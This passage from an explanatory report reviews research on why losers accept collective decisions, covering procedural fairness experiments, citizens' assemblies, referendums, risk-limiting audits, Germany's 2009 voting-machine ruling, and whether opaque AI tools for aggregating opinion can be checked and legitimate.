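Dawson tested two explanations for the growth in the gap. One is that democratic institutions have weakened. Independent courts and protected civil liberties limit what a government can do to people who voted against it, so defeat is worse for them when those limits disappear. The other is that hostility between political camps has increased, which makes defeat more painful. Dawson tested both using country ratings from V-Dem, a research project that tracks the state of democracy, and estimated how much of the growth accompanied changes in each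 country's ratings.

Changes in institutions accounted for 27% of the growth, with a 95% range of 15% to 47%. Changes in polarization accounted for 17%, but with a range of −14% to 57%, so the true figure could be zero. Dawson concludes that weaker institutions are the more likely explanation. The evidence for institutions is firmer, but the range for polarization is so wide that polarization could matter just as much. Changes in institutions also leave almost three-quarters of the growth unexplained, and something else, such as an economic crisis, might both weaken institutions and anger losers.

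Polarization does seem to affect how individuals take defeat. In the post-election surveys that Tomic and colleagues analysed, there was no substantial gap in satisfaction between winners and losers among the least polarized people, whose feelings about the parties differed little. Among the most polarized, the gap was about half a point on a five-point scale, mainly because losers were less satisfied. This is compatible with Dawson's result, since polarized people can take defeat worse even if rising polarization did not widen the gap.

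Christopher Anderson and Christine Guillory found in 1997 that the gap in satisfaction between winners and losers is smaller in countries whose institutions share power than in countries where one majority controls the government. Proportional representation, for example, encourages parties to form coalitions, which makes sharp changes of policy less likely. In Przeworski's terms, sharing power raises the value of losing a round. Later results have mostly been similar, but the studies compare countries that also differ in many other ways.

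A small gap in satisfaction with democracy between winners and losers can mean that the system treats both well, or that the election was a sham and both are dissatisfied. Fortin-Rittberger, Harfst and Dingler (2017), in *The costs of electoral fraud*, found that people in countries with high levels of electoral fraud were less satisfied with democracy, and that winning or losing affected their satisfaction only where officials ran elections impartially.

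### Whether losing causes the dissatisfaction

Most of this research compares people who voted for different parties, so it cannot establish that losing causes losers' dissatisfaction. *Reassessing the winner-loser gap in satisfaction with democracy* (Daoust, Nemčok and colleagues, 2024) tests this using elections after which nobody knows for weeks which parties will form the government. During those weeks, voters know how popular their party is, but not whether it will hold power. If being shut out of government makes people dissatisfied, losers interviewed just after the government is announced should be less satisfied than losers interviewed just before.

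Only three of 389 surveys fitted the design: Norway in 1997, the Netherlands in 2012 and Iceland in 2017. Losers' satisfaction did not fall after the announcement; the estimate was a rise of 0.04 standard deviations (95% range −0.29 to 0.36). Winners' satisfaction fell by 0.32, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Daoust and colleagues conclude that whether a party is in government does not explain the gap in these countries. Supporting a popular party may matter more, which would fit the finding by Tomic and colleagues that adjusting for party size makes the gap much smaller.

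The result for losers is weaker than it sounds, because the study cannot rule out a fall of 0.29 standard deviations, which is larger than the whole gap between winners and losers in the Dutch survey (about 0.2). All three countries are also stable democracies with proportional representation, where losing should hurt least.

The gap may also take time to appear. Bäckström (2025), in *Sore losers on election night?*, used 21 European survey samples for which interviewing was already under way when an election result became known. The day after, satisfaction rose among winners who were interested in politics, but not by enough to explain the gap. Where the government changed hands, a new gap took a few weeks to form, and traces of the old one remained in the meantime. Bäckström's explanation is that people gradually absorb what politicians, journalists and friends say about the result, though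 the study does not test this directly. If so, Daoust and colleagues may have looked too soon to see most of the effect, and leaders on the losing side have a few weeks to influence how their supporters take the defeat.

An unexpected loss in New Zealand did immediately lower satisfaction with democracy among the losing side. In 2017 the National Party came first in the election and seemed certain to lead the government, until a smaller party, New Zealand First, chose to govern with Labour. Tomic and colleagues compared people interviewed before and after the announcement. National and Labour voters were equally satisfied with democracy beforehand, but afterwards satisfaction fell by 0.30 points on a five-point scale among National voters and did not change among Labour voters.

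National's supporters had expected to win, which may have made the loss harder to accept, but the evidence on unexpected defeats is mixed. According to *Suspicious Minds*, an article on American presidential elections that reviews earlier work, Remain supporters who had expected to win the Brexit referendum were less satisfied with democracy than those who had expected to lose. Canadians who lost in 1997 showed no such difference. In the United States in 2012, surprised losers were no less satisfied with democracy than other losers, but they had less confidence in the electoral process.

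Losers who are dissatisfied with the way democracy works may still defend its rules. Tomic and colleagues also compared how far winners and losers agreed that the will of the majority should prevail even over minority rights, and that it is good to have a strong leader who bends the rules. On a five-point scale, the two sides differed by only 0.06 on each question, about a third of their difference in satisfaction, with winners slightly more favourable to unrestrained power. Devra Moehler (2009) used surveys from Afrobarometer, a polling network, and found that losers in Africa were keener than winners to defend political institutions against manipulation by elected leaders. Losers have an obvious interest in doing so, since those institutions protect them until they can win.

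### Fair procedures and favourable outcomes

The town's drivers lost a single policy decision, not an election. For decisions like this, the main dispute is about how much a fair procedure can do to make losers accept the result. The American psychologist Tom Tyler is a leading advocate of procedural fairness theory, which holds that people feel more obliged to accept a decision, even one they dislike, if they think the authority reached it fairly. Researchers in this tradition emphasise three qualities: voice, meaning that people can state their views beforehand; consistency, meaning that the authority is not biased; and dignity, meaning that it treats people with respect. One explanation for the effect is that fair treatment shows people that the authority values them and that they can trust it.

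Esaiasson and colleagues accept much of this but think that researchers have tested it in pieces. In 2009 they surveyed 500 articles on procedural fairness. Only 52 reported experiments that changed the procedure, and only three of those measured whether people accepted the decision. Most of the others related people's ratings of a decision's fairness to their other attitudes. But people who like a decision may judge the procedure more kindly, so perceived fairness may be partly a result of winning.

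Esaiasson and colleagues put these effects in one causal model to separate them. In the model, a procedure can lead people to accept a decision by making them think the process was fair. A favourable outcome can also affect acceptance, both directly and by making the process look fairer.

Their first experiment used 312 adults, whom they recruited among travellers at Gothenburg's central station. Participants said whether they supported a ban on religious symbols in local schools. They then read that the decision had been made either by a referendum or by expert administrators, and that the ban would or would not go ahead. The researchers assigned both the procedure and the result at random. Participants rated how fair the process had been and how willing they were to accept and comply with the decision. With every variable on a scale from 0 to 1, the effects were as follows:

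| Cause | Effect on | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Referendum instead of experts | Perceived fairness | 0.285 |
| Favourable outcome | Perceived fairness | 0.196 |
| Perceived fairness | Acceptance | 0.378 |
| Favourable outcome | Acceptance, directly | 0.323 |
| Referendum instead of experts | Acceptance, directly | −0.011 |

The total effect of the referendum on acceptance is 0.285 × 0.378 − 0.011, or 0.097. The total effect of a favourable outcome is 0.196 × 0.378 + 0.323, or 0.397. According to the model, people who got what they wanted from the experts would be about 0.30 more willing to accept the decision than people who lost a referendum.

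Esaiasson and colleagues ran 27 main experiments in Sweden. Fifteen compared a direct vote with a decision by experts or elected representatives. The other twelve changed details of a procedure, such as whether people could discuss the issue first, whether the ballot was secret, and whether representatives were chosen by election or lottery. The researchers say the outcome consistently had about twice as much effect as the procedure.

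Their numbers suggest that the outcome matters more than twice as much as the procedure. In the first experiment, its effect is about four times as large. Across all 27 experiments, the simple average of the total effects is 0.33 for the outcome and 0.04 for the procedure, and the procedure's effect was statistically significant in only seven. Some experiments share participants, so they are not 27 independent tests. Still, a two-to-one ratio fits only the few experiments in which the procedure mattered most.

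In one experiment, school classes received money and voted on whether to give it to Doctors Without Borders or spend it on a celebration. In some classes, the experimenter made the vote obviously unfair by siding with the losing option and making everyone vote again. Running the vote fairly raised acceptance by 0.135, compared with 0.249 for a favourable outcome. Secret ballots, election turnout and opportunities to discuss the issue had much smaller or no detectable effects. People may care much more about whether someone rigs a vote than about which of several decent procedures an authority uses.

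Nine of the experiments gave classes real money in this way, about $290 on average. The outcome had a smaller average effect in these experiments (0.21) than in those with imaginary decisions (0.39). The students usually discussed the choice for about 20 minutes and would be in class together the next day, which might have made losing easier to accept. Perhaps they also cared less about a party than adults do about religious symbols. Even in the experiments with real money, the researchers measured what students said they would accept, not how they behaved afterward.

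Since most participants were teenagers, Esaiasson and colleagues added a check with 1,001 adults from a randomly recruited Swedish panel. It used a live issue, whether the local municipality should ban begging. A favourable outcome raised stated acceptance by 0.416. Holding a referendum instead of leaving the decision to the council raised it by 0.024, too little to distinguish from zero.

In all 27 experiments, people who thought the process was fair were more willing to accept the decision, as Tyler would expect. In most of them, the actual procedure affected how fair people thought it was, but winning also made the process seem fairer in 25 of the 27. Surveys that link perceived fairness to acceptance therefore overstate how much an authority could increase acceptance by changing its procedures.

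Researchers may disagree partly because they have studied different kinds of decisions. Most research on procedural fairness concerns decisions about one person, such as a refused building permit, where an official can listen to the applicant and explain the refusal. A council that closes a street cannot do this for each of 4,000 people. The Swedish experiments varied voice and bias, but did not test whether it helps when officials treat losers with respect. Esaiasson and colleagues also allow that an authority may build trust by using fair procedures over many decisions, an effect that a single experiment would miss.

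Procedures also matter because they affect winners and losers alike, while no council can give everyone a favourable outcome. A better procedure raises a losing driver's acceptance much less than getting her way would, but it may raise the town's average almost as much. Closing the street gives 60% of residents what they want, compared with 40% if it stays open. Using the first experiment's figure, making those extra 20% into winners would raise average acceptance by 0.2 × 0.397, or about 0.08, and a referendum would raise it by about 0.10. With the averages from all 27 experiments, the gains are about 0.07 from the extra winners and 0.04 from a referendum.

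### Assemblies, from the inside and the outside

The citizens' assembly in Longueuil is an encouraging case. At the end of the weekend, Blais and colleagues asked 101 participants how satisfied they were with how it had gone. Over the four votes, 42 had never lost, 38 had lost once, 14 twice and seven three times. Satisfaction was unrelated to the number of defeats. Only two people were dissatisfied, and both had lost just once. Four of the seven who had lost three times were very satisfied.

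The study had so few frequent losers that it could have missed a small effect, though probably not a large one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimated difference in satisfaction between losing no votes and losing three was close to zero, with a 95% range from a fall of about 0.12 to a rise of about 0.13. In the questionnaire experiment in Ireland, by contrast, repeated defeats made people less willing to accept decisions. In Longueuil, participants spent three hours on each reform, heard an expert set out both sides, talked in groups of ten to twelve and then voted by secret ballot. The organisers repeatedly told them that there were no right answers.

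Who took part may matter as much as what they did. The organisers wrote to 4,000 addresses, got too few volunteers and then advertised on social media. Participants, who received $250, rated their interest in politics at 7.8 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.5 among people in Quebec generally. People willing to spend a weekend discussing election rules probably already like this kind of process.

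The topics were also fairly dull. The most heated debate was over whether permanent residents should be able to vote, because the question was connected with immigration. On that vote, 67% of the losers were very satisfied, the lowest of the four figures; the highest was 92%. This fits the idea that people accept losing more easily when the topic is calm, though the groups of losers were too small to prove it. The votes were also only advisory.

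Assemblies on electoral reform in British Columbia, Ontario and the Netherlands provide slightly better evidence. Blais and colleagues cite a 2011 book by Patrick Fournier and others, which reports that over 80% of people on the losing side were satisfied with the assembly's decision. Satisfaction with a decision is closer to consent than satisfaction with how an event went. But these assemblies lasted for months, and their members got to know each other and became attached to the institution.

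Most people affected by an assembly's recommendations never attended it. In 2022 Luxembourg's government convened a climate assembly of 100 people, who met over five weekends and made 56 recommendations. Paulis, Pilet and colleagues, in *When climate assemblies call for stringent climate mitigation policies*, surveyed 1,777 people who had not been members. The survey described five of the stricter proposals, including higher carbon taxes, and asked respondents whether they agreed with them and would accept the authorities carrying them out.

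Agreement with a proposal was the best predictor of accepting it, as Esaiasson and colleagues would expect. But people who disagreed with a proposal were more willing to accept it if they thought climate assemblies were a fair and legitimate way to make decisions. Paulis and colleagues conclude that assemblies can help to win losers' consent. Their survey cannot establish this, because people's views of assemblies were not randomly assigned. Someone who trusts public institutions may both think well of assemblies and accept policies she dislikes. The government had also declined to carry out one of the five proposals, a cut in livestock numbers, so on that question people were predicting their reaction to a hypothetical policy.

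An experiment in Ireland gives better evidence about cause. In *Scaling Up?*, Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) studied mini-publics, which are randomly selected groups of citizens who hear from experts, discuss an issue and make recommendations. They gave 1,309 people a description of an imaginary political decision that went against the participant's own view. The descriptions varied in whether a mini-public had given advice, whether the decision followed that advice, and whether parliament or a referendum made the decision.

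Losers thought the process was fairer, and were more willing to accept the decision, when a mini-public (a group of ordinary citizens who study a question and give advice) had taken part. However, this was largely limited to cases in which the final decision followed the mini-public's advice. Since every participant lost, the mini-public in those cases had recommended the opposite of what the participant wanted. People apparently find it easier to lose when such a group has disagreed with them than when it has agreed with them and been ignored.

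The condition that authorities follow the advice is hard to meet. Germann and colleagues note that the French government rejected 53% of the recommendations of its Citizens' Convention for Climate and modified another 37%. Whether politicians or a referendum overturned the advice made no difference to losers, though the researchers had expected them to mind a referendum less because citizens would be overruling other citizens. The benefits of mini-publics appeared mainly among people with little trust in politics, whose consent is most in doubt.

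### Referendums

In the Irish experiment, losers were considerably more willing to accept a decision from a referendum than one from parliament, and they thought the process was fairer. In the Swedish experiments, a direct vote helped only a little, though Esaiasson and colleagues still call it probably the most effective procedure available to an authority that wants acceptance. Some of the difference may be due to Ireland's history of settling major questions such as abortion and same-sex marriage by referendum, which may have made a referendum seem a more natural way to decide. Esaiasson and colleagues found no sign that procedures matter more to losers than to winners, so the fact that all the Irish participants were losers is a less likely explanation.

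Germann and colleagues cite Sofie Marien and Anna Kern's *The winner takes it all* (2018) among several studies in which referendums increased perceived legitimacy compared with decisions by elected representatives. Blais and colleagues cite it as evidence that people's acceptance of a referendum still depends on whether they got the result they wanted. These findings are compatible, because a referendum can make losing more acceptable and still leave it much less acceptable than winning.

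The referendum probably led more of the 4,000 drivers to accept the closure, but how many more is uncertain. The Irish results suggest that noticeably fewer would have accepted it if the council had closed the street on its own authority, while the Swedish results suggest that the difference would have been slight. All of these experiments described the referendum to participants as something that had already happened. In a real campaign, people have weeks to argue with their neighbours and hear their opponents' motives questioned, which could make losing easier or harder to accept.

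### How strong the evidence is

The conditions that go with acceptance differ in how well researchers have tested them, and some of the best-known ones rest on satisfaction alone.

| Condition | What researchers measured | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the outcome one wanted | Stated acceptance | Strong: a clear effect in all 27 experiments by Esaiasson and colleagues |
| Believing that the procedure was fair | Stated acceptance | Strong as a link, weaker as a cause, because winning also makes a procedure seem fair |
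| An unbiased vote instead of a rigged one | Stated acceptance | Moderate: one experiment with real money, in school classes |
| Institutions that share power or restrain winners | Satisfaction | Moderate: many countries and years, but no experiments |
| A referendum instead of a decision by politicians | Stated acceptance | Mixed: a considerable effect in Ireland, a slight one in Sweden |
| Advice from a mini-public that the authorities follow | Stated acceptance | Moderate: an experiment with imaginary decisions |
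| Taking part in an assembly oneself | Satisfaction | Weak: volunteers, quiet topics and no binding decisions |

The table does not include behaviour, and average survey answers may be a poor guide to it. Bäckström points out that the attacks on the US Capitol in 2021 and the Brazilian Congress in 2023 came months after the elections, when a survey from election night would have been long out of date. The attackers were also a tiny fraction of the people who had lost. In the town, 40 determined drivers, 1% of the losing side, could tear down the barriers on the main street. Even if all 40 told a survey that they rejected the result, the average answer would hardly change.

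## Whether losers can check the result

Some drivers who reject the street closure may think they didn't really lose, and with paper ballots they can check. Before voting starts, officials show everyone that the ballot box is empty and then lock it. Both campaigns send observers, who watch the officials unfold, sort and count the ballots and can object when a mark is unclear. The number of ballots has to match the number of people who voted. An observer only needs to be able to read and count. A driver who stays at home has to rely on an observer, but it can be one who also wanted the street to stay open.

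Losers who still have doubts may be able to get a recount. *Voter Perceptions of Trust in Risk-Limiting Audits* (2021) describes how the rules differ. Some countries have clear triggers, such as a margin below 0.5% or a petition from voters. In the United States, each state has its own rules. Many developing and post-conflict countries make no provision for recounts.

Where machines count the ballots, a sample is often enough to check the result. In a risk-limiting audit, which Mark Lindeman and Philip Stark described in 2012, officials draw paper ballots at random and read them by hand. The audit can stop as soon as it finds strong evidence for the reported result, according to Verified Voting (2025), an American group that campaigns for these audits. If a miscount produced the wrong winner, the audit will very probably lead to a full hand count before the result becomes final.

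Suppose a scanner reports 6,000 votes for closing the main street and 4,000 against. In one version of the audit, officials start with a score of 1 and draw ballots one at a time, putting each back. They multiply the score by 1.2 for every ballot in favour of closure and by 0.8 for every ballot against it. (These are the reported shares, 60% and 40%, divided by one half.) They stop when the score reaches 20. If the scanner was right, this takes about 150 ballots on average. If closure actually tied or lost, the score has no tendency to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. If the score never reaches 20, officials count all the ballots by hand.

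Closer results need far larger samples. If the scanner reported 5,100 votes to 4,900, the audit would take about 15,000 draws on average. That is more than the number of ballots, so the town might as well count them all.

### Whether checks make losers more trusting

An audit gives losers a good reason to believe the count, but it may not persuade them. Baltz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Audits of the 2020 American election show an accurate vote count*, compiled audits from across the country and found that officials had counted the votes accurately. Many supporters of Donald Trump, who lost, continued to think otherwise. Republicans who believed that Joe Biden was not the legitimate winner became somewhat less sure of their grounds without giving up the belief. The MIT Election Lab (2023) reports that, as evidence against the claims of fraud accumulated, the share of them who said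 they had "solid evidence" fell from 54% to 33%, and the share who said they had only a suspicion rose from 15% to 30%.

Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues (2023), in *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, ran experiments with 2,000 Americans. They told everyone that a Democrat had won a presidential election, and also told some of them that an audit had confirmed the result. Mentioning the audit alone made no difference. Adding how far the audited count differed from the original made people slightly more confident that the right candidate had won, but did not clearly make them more confident that officials had counted votes as voters intended. A 1% difference between the counts raised confidence in the winner about as much as a 0.02% difference.

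The researchers also asked people to choose which of two imaginary counties had the more reliable result. Publishing the audit's findings raised a county's chances of being chosen more than anything else did, and withholding them from the public lowered its chances the most. The number of errors, which ranged from zero to 100 ballots, had no consistent effect. Republicans and Democrats reacted similarly to most features of an audit, but each group was more willing to trust an election its own party had won.

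People seem to judge an audit by the proportion of ballots it covers. In the same experiment, checking 1% of the ballots made a county's result less convincing, while checking 10% made it more convincing. *Voter Perceptions of Trust in Risk-Limiting Audits* reports that 105 participants in the United States felt less confident when they learned how many ballots such an audit examines. This is a problem for risk-limiting audits, which need only a small sample when the result is decisive. The 150 ballots in the town's audit would be strong evidence, but a driver who had lost might notice only that officials had left 98.5% of the votes unchecked.

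Letting people see the ballots may work better. Case, Atkeson and colleagues (2026), in *Election Transparency*, surveyed 2,439 Florida voters. Some saw an audit report from their own county, and others explored a website with audit results and ballot images from Leon County. They conclude that viewing an audit can increase confidence, that the format matters, and that the interactive website shows promise.

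*County Election Administration Promotes Voter Confidence in US Elections for Election Losers* (Ritter, 2026) finds that between 2012 and 2022, the gap in confidence between winners and losers was smaller in counties that ran elections well, because losers were more confident there and winners were no more confident. But audits are only one of the 19 items in Ritter's measure of quality, which also includes rejected postal ballots and access for disabled voters. Well-run counties may also differ from others in ways that the measure misses. Overall, there is reasonable evidence that visible checks help a little, but none that they persuade most people who are convinced of fraud.

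### The German voting-machine ruling

Germany's highest court has considered what voters are entitled to check. In the 2005 parliamentary election, about two million Germans voted on computers made by the Dutch company Nedap. The machines stored votes only in electronic memory and displayed the totals at the end of the day. Two voters challenged the use of the machines. The interior ministry had refused to release the test reports, citing Nedap's company secrets.

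The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* (2009) held that this use of the voting machines was unconstitutional. The court required that citizens be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting "reliably and without special expert knowledge". Voters must be able to confirm that the machine recorded their vote correctly, and anyone interested must be able to confirm that the total follows from the votes. The on-screen message that a vote had been registered did not show which vote the machine had recorded. A printout of the totals let people check only that the number of votes matched the number of voters. A recount inside the machine would have repeated any error in the stored votes.

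The court rejected several substitutes. Officials had tested sample machines and sealed the real ones, and tampering was a crime, but citizens still had to take the result on trust. Publishing the source code would not have solved the problem, since only specialists can evaluate it. The judges also worried about scale, because one faulty program can affect every machine that runs it, whereas rigging a paper count takes a lot of effort and carries a high risk of discovery.

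The court also rejected secrecy and speed as justifications for the machines. A voter can check a paper record of her vote in private before it goes into the box, so secret ballots can still be counted in public. The constitution does not require a result on election night. The court did allow exceptions that serve other constitutional aims, such as postal voting, which lets more people take part.

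Electronic voting remained possible if the machine also produced a paper record, or if voters marked paper ballots for a scanner to count. The 2005 result stood because nothing indicated that any machine had malfunctioned. A loser who thought she had won could therefore have been mistaken, even if she was right that nobody could check the count. According to the Federal Returning Officer's *Voting machines*, 2005 was the last parliamentary election in which authorities could use the machines.

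The ruling governs elections to the German parliament, not consultations, but one of the court's reasons applies to any collective decision. When people can check a result, they can expose manipulation and refute unjustified suspicion. If the same standard applied to an AI aggregation system, each resident would need to be able to confirm that the system had recorded her view correctly. Anyone, including people who can't program, would also need to be able to check that the recorded views led to the result. A company could not meet this standard by releasing its model or by showing that the model had performed well in earlier tests.

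Keeping the original letters would make part of this possible. In the consultation described earlier, a model's mistakes turned a majority of 5,100 to 4,900 against the closure into a reported majority of 5,312 to 4,688 for it. Pairs of residents, one from each side, could read randomly chosen letters and score them as in the ballot audit. If the model's count were right, they would need to read about 1,500 letters on average to approve it. Because the count is wrong, they would have at most a 5% chance of approving it, provided they could agree on what each letter meant.

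This audit checks which side is larger, so it is little help to someone whose argument the model has missed. If a resident wrote about driving her disabled mother to the pharmacy, there would be only about a one-in-seven chance that 1,500 random draws included her letter. Predicted preferences raise a different problem, because when a model votes on behalf of a resident who expressed no view, there is no original vote to compare with the model's ballot. She could only look at the ballot and say whether she agreed with it.

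### Four sources of opacity

A system is opaque when the people it affects cannot find out how its input led to the result. In a 2016 article on machine learning, Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity: secrecy, lack of technical skill, and the complexity of the model itself. Language models add a fourth, because their output can change even when nothing relevant in the input has changed.

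| Source of opacity | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The ministry withholds test reports on Nedap's machines | Publishing them |
| Lack of expertise | A resident can't read the code for Polis, although it is public | Training, or an expert she trusts |
| Complexity of the model | Specialists can't say why a model predicted a particular ranking | A simpler model, or a check that doesn't depend on understanding it |
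| Unstable output | The same letters produce a different summary the next day | Repeated runs, with all the results published |

Publishing everything would remove only the secrecy. The fourth source needs a different remedy from complexity. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so running one twice on the same letters can produce different summaries. Rewording the instructions or reordering the letters may also change the summary, although Zhu and colleagues found no consistent advantage for opinions near the beginning or end.

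Engineers can make a run easier to repeat by fixing the random choices, but that doesn't make the result less arbitrary. Suppose a model recommends closing the main street, but would have recommended keeping it open if the letters had been in alphabetical order. Repeating the original run would produce the same recommendation without revealing that it depended on the order. A better check would be to run the model on 100 random orderings of the letters and publish how often it made each recommendation. If it recommended closure in 97 runs, the order would hardly matter, but if it did so in only 55, the council should treat the letters as inconclusive.

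### Does opacity make a decision illegitimate?

In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher argued that opacity threatens the right of governments to impose decisions. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit what people within the system can do. People can still make the final decision, so a council that relies on summaries from a language model could count as an algocracy. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

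1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to participate in them and understand them.
2. Increasing reliance on algocratic systems limits people's scope to participate and understand.
3. Therefore, reliance on such systems threatens the legitimacy of decision-making.

The first premise is a moral claim. Danaher thinks that legitimacy depends on both good results and a good procedure, and that respecting people as equals rules out coercing them through a process they can't examine. They need to be able to criticise the factors the system relies on, not just know what it is for, but they don't need to follow every detail.

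The second premise is a prediction about technology. Danaher accepts that designers could in principle build systems that people understand, but he sees three obstacles. Companies and governments have reasons to keep algorithms secret. Machine learning produces rules that even programmers may not be able to interpret. And new software usually runs on top of older software, so nobody understands the whole. His example is Amazon warehouses where an algorithm assigns each item to wherever there is space. The workers know this is efficient, but they can't find anything without the software.

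Systems that gather public opinion only partly fit the second premise. Polis lets thousands of people take part in writing a regulation, which is more participation than most laws get, even if few of them understand how the software grouped them. The first premise also needs to specify what people have to understand. In a referendum, the losers need to understand how the votes were counted, but nobody knows or has to explain why each of 6,000 people voted to close the street.

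Chomanski (2022), replying to Danaher in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*, reconstructs the argument in six steps:

1. Algocracy involves algorithms.
2. Algorithms are opaque.
3. Opacity prevents understanding and informed participation.
4. Without these, a government's decisions have no legitimacy.
5. So opacity undermines legitimacy.
6. So algocracy undermines legitimacy.

Chomanski doubts that Danaher fully accepts the fourth step and proposes a weaker one. In this version, a lack of understanding is a reason to think a decision is less legitimate, but other reasons may outweigh it. A government that wants to use an opaque system then has to justify doing so.

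Chomanski argues that publishing an algorithm doesn't satisfy even this weaker condition if learning to understand it is too expensive. He imagines a city that invites everyone to a public consultation but holds it somewhere reachable only by helicopter. Code that anyone may read but few can understand excludes people in a similar way, and the poorest will find it hardest to learn the skills. Most voters also have little reason to learn them, since one vote is unlikely to change anything. The German judges had reached a similar conclusion about source code.

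But Chomanski points out that human decision-makers are opaque too. He imagines a queen who judges criminal cases and gives harsher verdicts when she is hungry or her polo team has lost. A sage who never explains herself starts advising the queen, and independent auditors find that the verdicts become more accurate. Chomanski thinks we should welcome the sage. He also cites a review which found that the reasons judges give for sentences don't reliably indicate what influenced their decisions. In one study of bail, judges said they had weighed many factors but in fact followed prosecutors' recommendations. He suggests that if citizens already live under decisions they don't understand, they may have little to lose from algorithms that produce better ones.

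This reply works best for questions that have a right answer. The defendant is guilty or innocent, so the auditors have something to compare the verdicts with. Whether residents want the street closed is also a question of fact, but auditors can answer it only by going back to what the residents said. Chomanski's defence of opaque systems therefore depends on somebody being able to verify their results. It also compares algorithms with judges, but a public count of paper ballots is much less opaque than a judge. Replacing the count with a model would lose transparency that a courtroom may never have had.

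*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only because it leads to violations of duties and of the public's rights. For example, if officials owe residents an honest count but keep the ballots secret, residents can't tell whether they got one, or demand one if they didn't. But an algorithm does not seem to have duties in the relevant sense. Standards designed for human rulers therefore apply to it less forcefully, and critics of rule by algorithm need another basis for their objection.

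The argument matters most for an imagined government in which an algorithm rules and no person decides. In the town, the council chose the software and acts on its output, so the council still owes residents whatever it owed them before. On this account, a driver who can't find out how the software reached its result has a complaint against the council if this stops her from exercising a right, such as the right to an accurate count. Her complaint is much weaker if she only finds the mathematics difficult and can check the result another way.

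### Explaining a result and verifying it

Explaining a result means giving the reasons for it, while verifying it means showing that it follows from the input under the agreed rule. The town's paper count can be verified without explaining why people voted as they did. A language model can write a fluent explanation of a summary even if the summary left out half the letters.

Lazar (2022) argues that power is legitimate only if reasonably competent members of the community can determine that those who hold it are using it legitimately and with proper authority. He thinks members can determine this only if the powerful can explain their decisions, including the computational tools they used. A correct count would not satisfy him if nobody could explain why a council had the right to hold the vote.

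An explanation is often a statement of what would have changed the result, such as "you would have got the loan if you had earned twice as much". Chomanski objects that people need technical skill to know whether such a statement is accurate. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, argues that both this approach and publishing the algorithm leave the public dependent on others in problematic ways. A vote count is easier to explain this way, because anyone with the totals can check that closure would have failed if 1,001 of its supporters had switched sides.

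Boehmer (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Algorithmic Governance*, proposes explanations that let people verify a result without following the calculation. His example is a budgeting rule, the Method of Equal Shares, which is very hard to carry out by hand in a real city. The rule can also produce odd results, such as rejecting a project that would have won if one of its supporters had abstained. But the city can publish how much each voter notionally paid towards each winning project. Residents then need to check only that nobody spent more than their share, that every winning project received its full cost, and that the supporters of each losing project had too little left to pay for it.

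In the earlier budget example, where each voter had 10 units, the list would show six people paying about 8.3 each for project A and the other four paying 10 each for C. B's supporters would have only 10 units left, which is less than its cost of 50. Anyone can check this with simple arithmetic. But the same payments would have justified B instead of A, since both have the same cost and the same supporters. Voters can therefore use the list to confirm that the result was proportional, but not to check whether the council broke the tie honestly.

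### Recomputing a result from published votes

When a formula produces the result, losers can apply it themselves if they have the votes. In the example with 100 residents on Polis, Sunday closure beat full closure by 0.41 to 0.12, although fewer people supported it. A supporter of full closure who wanted to check this from start to finish would need the town to publish:

- every statement, including those that moderators removed, with their reasons
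- each participant's votes, under a random number instead of a name
- the group in which the software placed each participant, with the code and starting points it used
- the scoring formula and the rule that excludes people with fewer than seven votes

She could then multiply 73/82 by 3/22 on a calculator and get 0.12. Checking the groups is harder, because K-means needs a computer and can produce different groups depending on its starting points. Her side could ask an expert to check them, much as it sends an observer to a paper count, but fewer people could do this than could observe a count. Polis's scoring would therefore meet the German standard, but its grouping, which can determine the winner, would not.

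Publishing the votes would also reduce people's privacy somewhat, even without their names. If people can agree, disagree or pass on each statement, there are 2,187 ways to vote on just seven. Answers to different statements tend to be correlated, so many of these combinations will be rare or absent, but a neighbour who knows how a resident feels about seven local issues may still be able to pick out her votes from those of 100 people. He would then learn how she voted on everything else. The risk is much lower in a yes-or-no referendum, because thousands of ballots are identical.

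Participants would also need to know their own random number to check that the software recorded their votes correctly. But a resident who can find her row can prove how she voted, so an employer could demand that she do so. With a paper ballot, she can check her vote before putting it in the box and has nothing to show anyone afterwards.

The town could publish only the totals for each statement in each group, which would be enough to recompute the scores. Participants could log in to check their own votes, and inspectors from both sides could examine the full table in private. Residents would then have to trust the inspectors, and even totals can reveal individual votes when a small group is unanimous. This seems a reasonable compromise for a consultation about a street, but it would be harder to defend for a binding decision because the losers couldn't do the whole check themselves.

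### Voting on a text that a model wrote

Suppose instead that the Habermas Machine writes a statement for a group of residents, recommending that the street close on Sundays. For a complete record, the town would have to publish:

- the question and who chose it
- the residents' opinions and critiques
- every draft, including those that never reached the shortlist
- the predicted rankings and the residents' own rankings
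- the version of each model, with its instructions and settings

A patient resident could use the rankings to repeat the simulated election, though 32 drafts make 496 pairs to compare. She couldn't check the drafts the same way, because there is no single correct way to turn five people's opinions into a paragraph. Running the model again might produce 32 different drafts, but that wouldn't prove the originals were wrong. The privacy risk would also be higher than for Polis. People write about their health, families and businesses, and in a small town, removing the name from a letter about a disabled mother and the pharmacy would do little to hide who wrote it.

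The alternative is to let people vote on the statement afterwards. The town puts the finished text on a paper ballot, residents accept or reject it, and observers count the votes. Nobody has to publish a private opinion or understand the model. If the text passes by 6,000 votes to 4,000, the losers can verify that a majority accepted it, just as they could if councillors had written it in private. The Habermas Machine's participants make a final choice between the original statement and the revised one, but this doesn't show that a majority accepts either, because they can't reject both.

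A final vote can't show that the text was the best one available, or even the most popular. In the Polis example, 74 of the 100 residents agreed with full closure and 62 with Sunday closure. If they voted the same way in a final ballot, either proposal would pass on its own, so the one the model drafted would win. If that was Sunday closure, a supporter of full closure could check the count but would already have lost at the drafting stage. The town could reduce this problem by putting several texts on the ballot, including one written by critics of the model's version.

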